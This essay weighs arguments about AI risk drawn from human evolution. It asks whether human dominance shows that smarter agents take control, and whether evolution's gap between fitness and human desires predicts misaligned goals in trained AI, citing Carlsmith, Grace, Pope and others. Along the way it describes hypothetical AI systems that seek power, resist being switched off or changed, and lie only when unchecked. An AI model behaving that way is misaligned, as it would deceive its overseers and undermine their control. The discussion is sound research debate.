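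People and their societies also differ, so we can compare them with one another. People 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but no cities or rifles. Since then, human power over other species has grown enormously without any comparable growth in the brain, so brain size cannot explain the increase in power, and accumulated knowledge is a much better candidate. The comparison does not show whether a small-brained species could have accumulated that knowledge. Every known society has language, cooperation and culture, so comparing societies can show the effects of having more or less of these, but not of having none. Societies are also not independent of each other. Francis Galton raised this objection in 1889 to a survey of marriage customs by the anthropologist Edward Tylor, because neighbouring peoples might have copied a custom or inherited it from the same source. Biologists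 have the same problem when they compare related species.

The order of events can rule out some explanations too, since a cause cannot come after its effect. *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013) sets out the sequence. *Homo erectus* appeared about 1.9 million years ago with a brain three quarters the size of ours, and had spread as far as Southeast Asia by 1.6 million years ago. Its best-known tool, the handaxe, then hardly changed for over a million years, so a brain of that size was evidently not enough for rapid technical progress. The first solid evidence that hominins controlled fire dates from about 800,000 years ago, which suggests that they did not need fire to leave Africa.

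But these dates show when the evidence begins, and the trait may be older. Charred bones at earlier sites may be evidence of earlier fires, and archaeologists have since reported stone tools from 3.3 million years ago, before the first known members of our genus. Language leaves no fossils. Tennie, Premo and colleagues (2016) argue that there is little support for the usual assumption that the makers of early tools copied one another faithfully. If they did not, we cannot use the early tools to date the start of cumulative culture. The traits may also have reinforced each other. If better tools brought in more food, more food supported larger brains, and larger brains led to better tools, we could know which came first without knowing which mattered most.

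Experiments can separate causes that occurred together in history. *The Evolution of Intelligence* describes a task in which chimpanzees chose between two amounts of food and received the one they had *not* chosen. With real food, they chose the larger amount and so got the smaller one. When number symbols stood for the amounts, chimpanzees who understood the symbols chose the smaller number and got the larger meal. The animals had the same brains in both versions, so the symbols caused the improvement. This is good evidence that symbols can improve an animal's decisions, but it does not show that they did so in early humans, or that the effect was large enough to matter.

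To find the cause of a trait that only humans have, we would like to run human evolution again. *Replaying Evolution* (Blount, 2017) describes a thought experiment in which the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined letting life evolve again from a point in the distant past. Gould thought the outcome would be very different, because evolution is so sensitive to the details of history.

Biologists can rerun evolution with bacteria. Richard Lenski has kept twelve populations of *E. coli* evolving in his laboratory since 1988, and after about 31,000 generations one of them began to feed on citrate, which the species normally cannot do in the presence of oxygen. His team had regularly frozen samples, so they could restart that population from different points in its past. Bacteria from the first 15,000 generations never evolved the ability again, while some later ones did, which suggested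 that an earlier mutation had made it more likely. Although the trait had appeared in only one population, the team could still learn something about its cause by using the frozen samples. Researchers can't do the same for human traits because they have no ancestral population, such as *Homo erectus*, to restart.

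## Does human dominance over other animals show that more intelligent systems take control?

The gorilla argument depends on the causal claim that humans control other species because humans are more intelligent. We can't rerun human evolution to test this claim, but we can check whether it fits what we know about other animals, history and the differences between individual people.

### The argument in steps

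In his book *Human Compatible*, quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, Russell writes that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage about ten million years ago. His gorilla problem is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

*AGI safety from first principles* (2020), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, presents what he calls the second species argument. Human intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and so control the world more than any other species does. Ngo argues that AI systems will eventually be better than people at the tasks that give people this control, and that if the systems don't want to obey, humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith,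 2021) describes a version in which chimpanzees, if they had been able to choose, should have been careful about creating humans, and people should be careful about creating agents more intelligent than themselves.

These versions combine into an argument with six steps.

1. Humans control what happens to other animals.
2. They have this control because they are more intelligent than other animals.
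3. So agents much more intelligent than humans would be able to take control from humans.
4. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans and pursue large-scale goals of their own.
5. Those goals will conflict with what people want.
6. So the AI systems will take control of humanity's future.

Only the first three steps rely on the human case. Step 1 is fairly safe, although Carlsmith notes that human control over other species has limits. Step 2 is the claim about cause, and step 3 extends it to machines.

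Step 2 is uninformative if "intelligent" just means "good at achieving goals", because whoever is in control then counts as intelligent. Carlsmith avoids this problem by using the word for a cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. He accepts that these abilities are separate but thinks one agent can still be more intelligent than another overall, just as a mansion can be better to live in than a shack.

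*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) observes that tigers and gorillas are stronger than people but depend on people for their survival. It also cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who noted that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. These points make step 3 sound like a wider pattern, which raises the question of how many cases that record contains.

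### Chimpanzees and leopards

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, looks for further cases among animals of different intelligence that live side by side. Chimpanzees share their habitat with lions and leopards and are presumably smarter than either. Yet these cats quite often kill chimpanzees, and chimpanzees do not radically reshape their surroundings for their own purposes. The post's author, a self-described non-expert, knows of no pattern in which smarter animals wipe out less intelligent ones that threaten them, or in which the smartest animal in an area controls the rest.

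Other writers have added more pairs of animals. Carlsmith says that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) makes the same point about elephants and moths.

With humans as the only case, Laplace's rule gave a probability of 2/3 that the next highly intelligent species would take control. If we add these three pairs as failures, there is one success in four trials, and the rule gives (1+1)/(4+2), or 1/3. The pairs are not a random sample, and it would be easy to list hundreds more that failed in the same way. The claim that the more intelligent species takes control is false as a general rule about animals.

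A defender of the gorilla argument can reply that these animals belong in a different sample from humans. One reader of the post objected that humans are the only case above a certain threshold, and that below it other differences between species matter more than intelligence. The post's author had reached a similar view, that a qualitative divide separates humans from other animals and that animals on the human side win.

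This reply deals with the leopards, but it also changes what the argument has to show. If what matters is being above the threshold, an AI system would gain no advantage over humans just by crossing it, because humans already have. For the argument to work, either there must be a second threshold that AI systems will cross and humans won't, or additional intelligence must bring control even among those above the first. The human case supports neither possibility, because it includes only one crossing and no contest between two species that had both crossed. The post's author could think of several things that might amount to a second threshold, but had seen no reason to be, say, 90% confident that there will be one.

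It would help to know what the first threshold was. Readers of the post suggested making weapons better than other animals' teeth and claws, storing food and building shelters, and cooperating on a large scale. All of these fit the human case, but a single case can't show which of them was the cause. The suggestion with the most research behind it is cumulative culture.

### Power from accumulated knowledge

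The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues for this explanation in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). According to a summary by a reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, Henrich describes tests in which some chimpanzees show better working memory than people, react faster in complex tasks, and do better at games where the best strategy is to choose at random. People are better at learning by watching others and live in larger groups, and these two advantages let their culture accumulate. The accumulated culture also affected human biology. Once people processed their food, they could manage with smaller stomachs and support bigger brains, which could acquire more culture.

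Henrich's stronger evidence comes from people who lacked the relevant knowledge. European explorers repeatedly died in places where hunter-gatherers knew how to live. Some isolated societies lost the ability to make boats and other complex tools after their population fell below a critical size. In both cases, people with the same brains had less power when they had less knowledge.

The timing of human power also suggests this. The dates in the first two rows of this table come from Klotz (2026), *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, and those in the next three come from the discussion of the LessWrong post.

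| Event | Years ago | Share of our species' history already over |
|---|---|---|
| First *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 0% |
| Symbols and complex tools | 77,000 | 74% |
| Farming | 12,000 | 96% |
| First known city | 9,000 | 97% |
| Writing | 5,000 | 98% |
| Industrial revolution | about 250 | 99.9% |

The writer David Chapman concludes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the gains since the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from greater innate intelligence. The claim about the industrial revolution is very plausible, since 250 years is only about ten generations. But the claim about early humans goes too far, because hunter-gatherers had spread to nearly all the large landmasses before anyone farmed, while chimpanzees never left Africa.

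The brain still matters. An educated person can learn about the history of the universe, and no chimpanzee can, however much human culture surrounds it. Humans would lose most of their power if they lost their culture, or if they kept it but had chimpanzees' brains. So step 2 is partly right. Humans could not have gained control without their intelligence, but they had the same kind of intelligence during the 96% of their history when they had no farms or cities.

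### A step that happens only once

The writer Magnus Vinding thinks the cultural explanation undermines the analogy with AI. In *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017), he calls the brain a modest part of the story of how humans came to rule the Earth. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), he argues that chimpanzees have no symbolic language and no technology that builds on earlier technology, while humans have a great deal of both. He calls this a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated. For example, astronomers can already predict the movements of the planets, so they can only make those predictions more accurate. Biologists have already worked out the main outline of the history of life, so no AI system can be the first to discover it.

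Vinding also denies that advanced AI will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to chimpanzees. Physics, economics and game theory apply to any agent, so people can work out in general terms what a far more capable agent could and couldn't do. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish can't understand people mainly because goldfish seem incapable of any abstract thought.

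*How Smart Are Humans?*, another forum post, similarly hypothesizes that only humans have an innate capacity for complex language, and that they are otherwise perhaps 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates. According to the post, this roughly fits everything we observe. If the hypothesis is true, most of the gap between humans and apes comes from language, a single gain that AI systems cannot repeat, and we might get "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

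A very large gap in power can open between two groups that both have language, even though, as Vinding rightly says, nobody can invent language twice. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI, a research institute that works on risks from AI. Someone from 1517 who saw the design of a modern air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. People in 1517 had language, books and technology that had been improving for thousands of years, but they would have been helpless against an army from 2017. People's brains were much the same in both periods, and the difference in power came from 500 years of accumulated knowledge.

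A general understanding of an opponent doesn't give anyone control over it either. A chess player can know exactly how a computer program chooses its moves and still lose to it every time.

### Do the most intelligent people hold the most power?

If humans and AI systems are both past the threshold, the relevant question is what extra intelligence does beyond it. Here the human sample is large, because there are billions of people and they differ in intelligence.

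Klotz notes that cognitive ability is among the strongest predictors of a person's education, income and occupational status. But a predictor that is good by the standards of social science can still leave most of the variation unexplained. A correlation of 0.3, for example, accounts for only 9% of it. Having a high income is also very different from having control over other people.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), by the researcher Katja Grace, makes more of this. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from other people's intelligence, saved up over thousands of years, and from living among people who coordinate well. Within modern society, Grace says, geniuses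 live much like everyone else. (She asserts this without measuring it, though it's hard to think of a country whose cleverest citizens run it *because* they are its cleverest.)

Grace argues that if an AI system is somewhat cleverer than one person, we should compare its likely achievements with one person's. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously intelligent mathematician John von Neumann among them. She says that expecting such a system to outdo a whole society's weapons programme is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

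Differences in intelligence among people may be a poor guide to whether more intelligent AI would take control if they are tiny compared with the difference between people and future AI. Some writers picture a scale with rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, the average human at 98 and Einstein at 100, and advanced AI several hundred points higher. On that scale, nobody should expect Einstein's two-point advantage over the average human to give him control over other people.

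Vinding disputes the scale with an example from chess. Players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. If the difference is *D*, the weaker player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}}$$

A beginner at chess might have a rating of 300, an expert has at least 2000, and the highest any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate about 3600. If so, the range among humans is more than three times as wide as the gap between the best human and perfect play. Computers needed over four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating novices to beating the world champion.

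Chess shows that the human range can be wide, at least in one game. But this is little reassurance about control, because a gap that is small next to the human range can still decide nearly every game. With Vinding's gap of 718 points, the formula predicts that Carlsen would score about 1.6 points in a hundred games against the perfect player. Grace argues more generally that where the result depends on being better than an opponent, further improvement stays valuable for as long as the opponent improves too. She contrasts this with the many tasks where there is little left to gain, since nobody can play noughts and crosses better than perfectly and a fork is already about as good as it will get.

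People also live under laws and among others who can band together against them. Even a very clever person is only one person and needs sleep. This limits what we can learn about AI systems from geniuses, since a company can run many copies of the same system and none of them gets tired.

### Could AI systems accumulate knowledge faster?

If culture gave humans their power, AI systems may be better placed to gain power than a comparison of individuals suggests. A human expert takes twenty or thirty years to train, while engineers can copy a trained AI system. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* adds that merging what two systems know, though harder than copying, will probably be much easier than merging what two people know. On this view, human language is a rather primitive way to move knowledge between minds, and AI systems could do far better.

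The same commenter gives a reason, which doesn't depend on counting cases, to think that intelligence can go well beyond the human level. Culture can change a way of life within centuries, while natural selection usually needs far longer to change a brain. So the first species that can accumulate enough culture to take over will do so before evolution has had time to make it much better at accumulating culture. We should therefore expect that species to be barely good enough. The long delay before humans began farming fits this. The argument counts against the idea that humans are near the limit, but it doesn't show that anything more intelligent than us will take control.

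Accumulated human knowledge may not be necessary in some fields. Yudkowsky points to the board game Go, in which human masters learn from a huge stock of past games and from other masters. The program AlphaGo started from a record of such games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none of them and played far better than any human after three days of playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. An AI system learning medicine or politics by trial and error would have to wait for real-world results.

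Grace accepts that AI systems are probably better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, so the cultural explanation makes them no less likely to outperform humans. But she argues that people get most of their power from their place in society, through things like a job, legal rights, an audience or an office. AI systems do not get these automatically. If owners collect the money their systems earn, the systems may contribute a great deal to human technology without gaining much power.

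Yudkowsky thinks it hardly matters whether we imagine one mind or a hundred working together, if the result behaves coherently and pursues goals. *How Smart Are Humans?* agrees that unchecked AI systems would end up with most of the power on Earth whatever the source of their advantage, but argues that the source affects what people can do about it. If the danger lies in many near-human systems pooling what they learn, people can stop them from interacting freely and still get useful work from them. There is no comparable precaution against a single mind that is overwhelmingly intelligent by itself.

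### Does intelligence help a species last?

Klotz questions how valuable general intelligence is. Horseshoe crabs have nothing like it, yet they have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. After the asteroid impact that killed most dinosaurs, the survivors tended to have small bodies and varied diets, and many lived in burrows or water. Researchers who study such extinctions do not list intelligence among the traits that helped. Klotz also thinks intelligence may be the only survival strategy that endangers the species that uses it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop farming and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons.

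Evidence from other species on whether larger brains aid survival is mixed. Birds with relatively large brains die at lower rates in the wild. But mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and produce smaller litters. A larger brain can thus help an individual animal survive while making its species more likely to go extinct.

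Klotz's comparison of humans with horseshoe crabs is not quite fair, because horseshoe crabs are a group of related genera and humans are a single species. A closer counterpart to the crabs would be something like the primates, which have lasted tens of millions of years. Klotz concedes that picking out long-lived lineages ignores the unintelligent ones that died out, and that 300,000 years is too short a record to show that intelligence is harmful.

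Survival is also different from control. Horseshoe crabs may well outlast us, but people catch them and draw their blood to test medicines for contamination. An AI system that took control and then destroyed itself within a century would fail by Klotz's measure, but the people it had taken control from would be no better off. His argument is stronger against a different claim, that intelligence must be good for whoever has it.

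### Why most goals make power useful

Many people who worry about AI don't base their argument on the intelligence gap. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts the reasoning of optimists and pessimists about AI risk, only four speakers argue that a much more intelligent AI would be uncontrollable because of the intelligence gap itself. Twelve argue that AI systems with misaligned goals would try to preserve themselves and acquire resources, and would displace humanity in the process.

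The second argument starts from the premise that power is useful. People want very different things, but nearly all of them could get more of what they want with more money. Similarly, Transpolitica says, an AI system with almost any goal will be more likely to achieve it if it has more computing resources and better security, and if nobody switches it off or changes its goal. The system doesn't need ambition or emotion to seek these things, only the ability to recognize that they help.

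A toy calculation shows the logic. Suppose an agent can reach *k* outcomes if it gives up power and *m* different outcomes if it keeps it. If its favourite is equally likely to be any of them, the chance that it does best by keeping power is

$$\frac{m}{m+k}$$

With one outcome on the first side and nine on the second, this is 90%. The calculation uses no evidence about primates. Its weak point is the assumption that every outcome is equally likely to be the favourite. Developers do not choose goals at random, and a system that cares only about finishing a short task has little reason to gather resources for the long term. Grace says that a person who mainly wants to win the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend the time accumulating money to invest in better chess.

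Taking power can also do the taker more harm than good. A commenter on the LessWrong post describes the Hawk–Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price devised in 1973 to explain why animals often settle disputes without serious fights. Two animals want a resource worth *V*. Hawks fight for it and doves give way, and a hawk that loses to another hawk suffers an injury that sets it back by *C*. If *C* is larger than *V*, the population settles at a mix in which the proportion of hawks is *V*/*C*. If the resource is worth 2 and the injury sets the loser back by 10, a fifth of the animals are hawks. Gorillas cannot harm humans enough to deter their expansion, but people may well be able to harm AI systems' interests, at least at first. *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do* discusses mutualism, a peaceful arrangement in nature in which each species provides something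 the other needs, as a possible model for AI and humans.

The commenter adds that in such games the cleverer player doesn't always win. If two drivers race towards each other and one has visibly committed to going straight, a rational opponent will swerve. But the other post lists making credible commitments among the things AI systems could do better than people, so this point may not favour humans.

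Carlsmith bases his own case on the usefulness of power. He calls the comparison with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight" and then states six premises without mentioning human evolution. First, by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. Second, people will have strong incentives to build them. Third, systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look good enough to use. Fourth, some systems in use will seek power and cause damage on the order of a trillion dollars. Fifth, this power-seeking will grow until humanity has permanently lost its power. Sixth, that loss will be a catastrophe.

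Each premise's probability assumes the earlier premises are true, so the probabilities multiply. Someone who gave each of the six premises a 60% chance would put the chance that all are true at 0.6<sup>6</sup>, or just under 5%. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5% in 2021, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. Readers who disagree can say which probability they think is too high and why, which is hard to do with the gorilla analogy.

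But an incentive to seek power is not enough to gain it. Gorillas would also benefit from power over humans, but they don't have it. The argument still needs a reason to think AI systems could succeed. Carlsmith's first premise doesn't rely on the human case for this, although this is where that case seems most tempting as evidence. The premise specifies systems that outperform people at science, engineering, strategy and persuasion, which are the kinds of task that bring power today. Ngo's version similarly refers to the tasks humans use to maintain their control. Both replace "more intelligent than humans" with ability at particular tasks, which people can measure and which has a historical record. As Klotz observes, human groups with more sophisticated technology have tended to prevail over those with less. The winners did not need better brains, and there are many such episodes, even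 if they are not all independent of one another.

Human dominance is still useful as an existence proof that a species can gain control over stronger animals through abilities those animals lack, without the animals intending it or being able to reverse it. This refutes the claims that intelligence could *never* matter that much and that physical strength would be enough to protect us. To support a forecast, step 3 needs evidence about contests between agents that all have language and technology. History supplies some, but only among humans with human motives.

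Carlsmith considers one difference between the apes and us more important than the point about the mice. The apes did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas people will control much of the process that produces advanced AI. Whether that control is good enough depends on how training gives AI systems their goals.

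## Does human evolution show how trained AI systems will turn out?

Training repeatedly adjusts an AI system's internal numbers, called parameters, until the system scores well on some measure. Natural selection did something comparable with genes and eventually produced people. The online dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* sets out an argument in which this is "the one case we have of a process creating general intelligence". The sample is the same as in the gorilla argument, but the trait is now a gap between what a process selected for and what its product wants.

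### From genes to goals

Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Genes that raised this fitness became more common over millions of years. Yet people use contraception, adopt strangers' children and take vows of celibacy.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) set out how AI safety researchers usually use this observation. A training algorithm searches for a system that scores well on some objective. Sometimes the system it finds also searches for ways to reach an objective, as people do when they make plans. The two objectives may differ. If they do, the system may behave well while both call for the same actions and badly once they don't.

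Nate Soares (2022) argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and that both habits happened to spread their genes. Apes couldn't have done these things for the sake of their genes, because they couldn't reason about genes. Their human descendants can, but they invented condoms rather than start eating and mating for that reason. Soares expects something similar in AI. He predicts that a system's abilities will leap forward across many fields at once, which he calls the sharp left turn, and that the good behaviour its developers saw earlier will turn out to be shallow.

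Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) repeat the argument about goals in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people care about things that used to go along with fitness, such as friendship, love and family, and hardly at all about fitness itself. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* offers a way to check this on oneself. Suppose someone offered to kill you now and use your atoms to build an entity that would spread your genes as widely as those atoms could. A being that wanted only fitness would find this about the best offer imaginable.

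The human case proves that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a forum post hostile to the argument from evolution, accepts this. The dispute is over whether the human case also makes such an outcome probable for AI.

### Garfinkel's challenge

The researcher Ben Garfinkel asked whether we would feel any safer if evolution had turned out the other way. Suppose selection had produced people who cared only about preserving their genes. By analogy, training would tend to produce AI systems that cared only about preserving their parameters, and such a system would have an obvious reason to resist its developers. That seems more alarming than the truth, which is that people care about all sorts of things. So it is odd to cite the truth as a reason for alarm. (Garfinkel found his own argument a little sophistic and wasn't sure he endorsed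 it.)

This table uses likelihood ratios, with invented figures, to make the difficulty clearer. In each row, someone starts out 50% confident that training will produce dangerous goals, then learns that humans care about things other than their genes.

| How the person sees it | Probability of the observation if training is dangerous | Probability if it is safe | Confidence in danger afterwards |
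|---|---|---|---|
| Expected either way, slightly more so if dangerous | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| Expected either way, slightly less so if dangerous | 0.90 | 0.95 | 49% |
| Surprising if training is safe | 0.95 | 0.10 | 90% |

The observation justifies a large update, as in the last row, only if we have reason to think that a process safe for AI developers to use would nearly always have given apes an explicit desire to spread their genes. Otherwise, we are in one of the first two rows, where the observation barely changes our estimate.

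The table also shows why opposite findings about humans can't both make danger more probable. If learning that humans care about many things makes it more probable, then learning that they care only about their genes would have had to make it less probable. Anyone who would have been more worried by either finding should already have been more worried before learning which was true.

Garfinkel matches genes with parameters, but we could instead match fitness with the training score. Humans who cared only about their genes would then correspond to AI systems that care only about scoring well. Whether that is alarming depends on how well the score measures what people want and on what a clever system could do to inflate it. We can't tell from the human case which match is right.

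Garfinkel thinks particular human drives are more informative than the overall gap. People whose genes led them to set themselves on fire tended not to pass those genes on, and people today strongly want to avoid being on fire. Violence is a harder test. By high-end estimates, the average human ancestor killed about a quarter of a person, so selection must sometimes have rewarded killing, though it often punished it. Most people now find it very hard to kill anyone. But strong incentives overcome this reluctance, a small minority barely feel it, and it is weaker when people use methods our ancestors didn't have, such as drone strikes. Garfinkel gave this record a B− as evidence that rewarding peaceful behaviour would produce peaceful AI systems.

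A researcher who answered him agreed that the human case is not much evidence of anything, but argued that the worry doesn't depend on it. Training requires certain behaviour in certain situations. Many different goals would produce that behaviour, and we can't tell from training alone which one a system has. For example, developers might train a system to answer truthfully, using questions whose answers they know. The result could be a truthful system or one that lies only when people can't check, and both would get the same score in training.

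This version leaves open how likely the bad outcome is. That depends on which of the many suitable goals a given kind of training tends to find first, and evolution's tendencies may differ from those of the algorithms that train AI systems. Researchers can study those algorithms' tendencies by experimenting on trained models.

### Was fitness ever the target?

The argument so far assumes that evolution had a target for people to miss. Some critics deny this, and a little moth-breeding shows why.

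Suppose I like pale moths and have 100 to breed from. Colour depends on one gene with a light version and a dark version. To begin with, 36 moths have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. I breed from every moth that looks pale enough, which turns out to be all 36 of the first kind, 36 of the second and 8 of the third. If each of these passes on 100 copies, the next generation receives 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. There were 120 light copies and 80 dark ones at the start, so the fitness of the two versions is

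$$\frac{5400}{120} = 45 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2600}{80} = 32.5$$

The light version has the higher fitness, but I was breeding for pale moths, not for fitness. The two numbers measure how strongly I favoured pale moths. If I switched to breeding for dark moths next year, the dark version would become the fitter one. A similar switch happened with England's peppered moths, which became darker when factories blackened their surroundings and paler again when the air cleared.

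Selection doesn't reliably raise the average fitness of a population. If a few plants in a field of bushes evolve trunks, they shade their neighbours and spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other and grow wood with energy that could have gone into fruit, so each leaves fewer offspring than the bushes did.

On this view, evolution selected for a long list of particular traits, and people still have most of them. They want sex, status, food and the survival of their children. In one 2022 survey, 22% of people neither had nor wanted children, which leaves 78% who did. People also limited their families long before modern contraception, often by neglecting or killing infants, and foragers tended to have fewer children than farmers. So condoms may have made an old choice easier rather than breaking a link that had held until then. (Infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception,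 though. The mother has already been through a dangerous pregnancy, and cheap contraception has had large effects wherever it has arrived.)

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also points out that "gene" can mean either a stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity, whatever that unit is made of. Selection works on genes in the second sense. If it favoured making as much DNA as possible, animals' cells would be full of spare copies, which take very little energy to make. But our red blood cells don't even keep the DNA they start with. So the fact that few people want more DNA in the world doesn't show that human desires differ from what selection favours. Many people do want to pass on some of their traits, which is much closer to what selection favours. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* appeals to the opposite intuition by asking whether you would mind if your children gave up their genomes and moved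 to silicon. Someone who wouldn't mind cares about the children themselves, whatever carries their traits.

The objection refutes the claim that evolution had one fixed goal that people betrayed. Developers can hold a training objective constant, which rarely happens in nature, so an AI system might match its objective more closely than people match theirs. But the objection doesn't refute the abstract argument, which requires only a record of which behaviour did well in which circumstances. Some human drives are also so general that they do little to determine how people satisfy them. Curiosity and the fear of death are presumably ancient, and within the last few centuries they have led people to launch rockets and eradicate smallpox. An outsider who had watched early humans testing which plants were edible would hardly have predicted either, even if the drives themselves never changed.

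### Are humans a success by evolution's standard?

If fitness is the standard, humans have arguably done very well. They outnumber all the other great apes by thousands to one. According to the philosophers Boudry and Friederich in *The Selfish Machine*, humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the weight of the world's mammals. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* concludes that human intelligence enormously increased the quantity evolution was in effect maximising, when it might have reduced that quantity to zero.

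The same post argues that if intelligent species often turned against their own reproduction, we should find traces of dinosaurs that became clever and then suddenly died out, or the ruins of elephant cities. It finds no such traces. Looking for them is sensible, but geologists might not recognise traces that old. Our own survival is hardly evidence that such failures are rare, because we couldn't have observed our own failure. It's also possible that no other lineage on Earth ever became intelligent enough to fail in this way.

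Those who call humans an alignment failure look instead at what individuals try to do. A man today could have hundreds of children by donating to sperm banks, with little effort or expense, yet hardly anyone does. One reader of *The Evolution Argument Sucks* rates the human record as well above chance but well below the best possible, and thinks that whether to call this "aligned" or "misaligned" is therefore a matter of interpretation.

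The post suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce might have resulted in fewer people, because they would have had less time for the work that led to industry and the population boom. A reader asked how anyone could measure that. We can't, because we would need another human species with a different balance of drives.

For AI, the choice between the two measures depends on how many systems hold power. Suppose a single system took control and cared about human welfare only as much as a randomly chosen person cares about having as many descendants as possible. Few of us would accept that risk, even though the human population has grown so large. Now suppose power is spread over thousands of systems whose aims conflict, except that each cares slightly about people. Because they share that concern, they might together protect human welfare, much as human societies have kept producing children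 although most individuals cared more about other things.

This more hopeful picture holds only if the systems' other aims are independent of one another. A thousand copies of one system would share all their aims, so for this purpose they would count as one system.

### Pope's mechanism

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) disputes the second half of the argument, about sudden gains in ability. Pope accepts that human abilities rose suddenly and offers an explanation.

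In most animal species, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Only genes carry over, and selection changes them slightly in each generation. Pope supposes, conservatively, that a brain makes two small adjustments per second. Over a 20-year generation, that comes to about 1.2 billion adjustments, while evolution makes one.

Culture kept some of this learning from being lost. If people pass on just one ten-thousandth of what they learn, the total still grows by the equivalent of more than 100,000 adjustments per generation. Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. This treats all adjustments as equally useful, though he suspects that a brain's are worth more than evolution's. On this account, the leap didn't require a sudden improvement in the brain. Brains improved gradually, but this made little difference until individuals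 could pass on what they had learned.

AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than into millions of small ones that they delete. They do start each new model from scratch, but each new leading model uses far more computing power than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that each uses ten times as much. Then all the earlier models together used

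$$\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{1000}+\dots=\frac{1}{9}$$

of what the newest one uses. Even if developers could recover every bit of that work, they would gain about 11%, and nothing like a factor of 100,000.

Pope says that a developer who wanted to repeat evolution's leap by the same route would have to build a learner whose objective omits human values, give it about a billion times more learning than the process that shaped it, and let it run unsupervised. He thinks nobody would do this even if they cared only about performance. Researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop, and one well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner loop. Other researchers later removed nearly all of the inner loop's computation and got about the same performance.

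Pope argues that if we understand the mechanism behind the human leap, and AI development lacks it, we should stop mentioning evolution when we forecast AI, even as an illustration. He imagines a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Carmakers that don't use landmines still have fuel tanks to worry about, but this company's explosions give them no evidence about whether their own cars will explode.

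### Is the mechanism known?

Pope's rule is sound, and it fits Norton's account of when a single case supports a wider conclusion. Pope's first condition, that we understand the mechanism, is the weak point. Our knowledge of why human abilities rose comes from the one time it happened, and an improvement in the brain, such as a new capacity for language, could also explain that rise. If a small change to a learner can greatly change what it can do, AI developers might stumble on such a change too.

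The calculation doesn't settle this, because nobody has measured the share of knowledge that early humans passed on. If it was one ten-thousandth, culture should have overtaken evolution almost at once, yet early humans went through very long periods with little technical progress. If it was closer to one billionth, culture would have been no faster than evolution. Pope's account can therefore match either a sudden rise or a slow one, depending on the share he has to assume. But it does show that culture could have produced an enormous acceleration without a better brain, which makes the leap much less mysterious.

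His second condition is also open to dispute. Pope describes two ways that AI progress could speed up sharply: AI systems could take over AI research, or they could gather and refine their own training data. He admits that the second resembles culture, and considers it riskier because the feedback could carry a system away from human values. A defender of the sharp left turn can say that a speedup like this is all they were worried about. Pope answers that neither route would suddenly make use of learning that had previously been wasted, so the jump would be smaller and people could run experiments along the way.

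But a jump in ability smaller than a hundred-thousandfold could still be too fast for the people supervising a system to keep up. They need methods for keeping systems in line that still work as the systems become more capable. Pope considers whether such methods will hold up without appealing to evolution, as his own rule requires. He lists eight methods and eleven recent technical advances, and expects ordinary engineering to fix any clashes between them, with the main exception of methods that depend on the details of a model's internal structure. He also urges researchers to test each method with each advance, which they can do without resolving any questions about human evolution.

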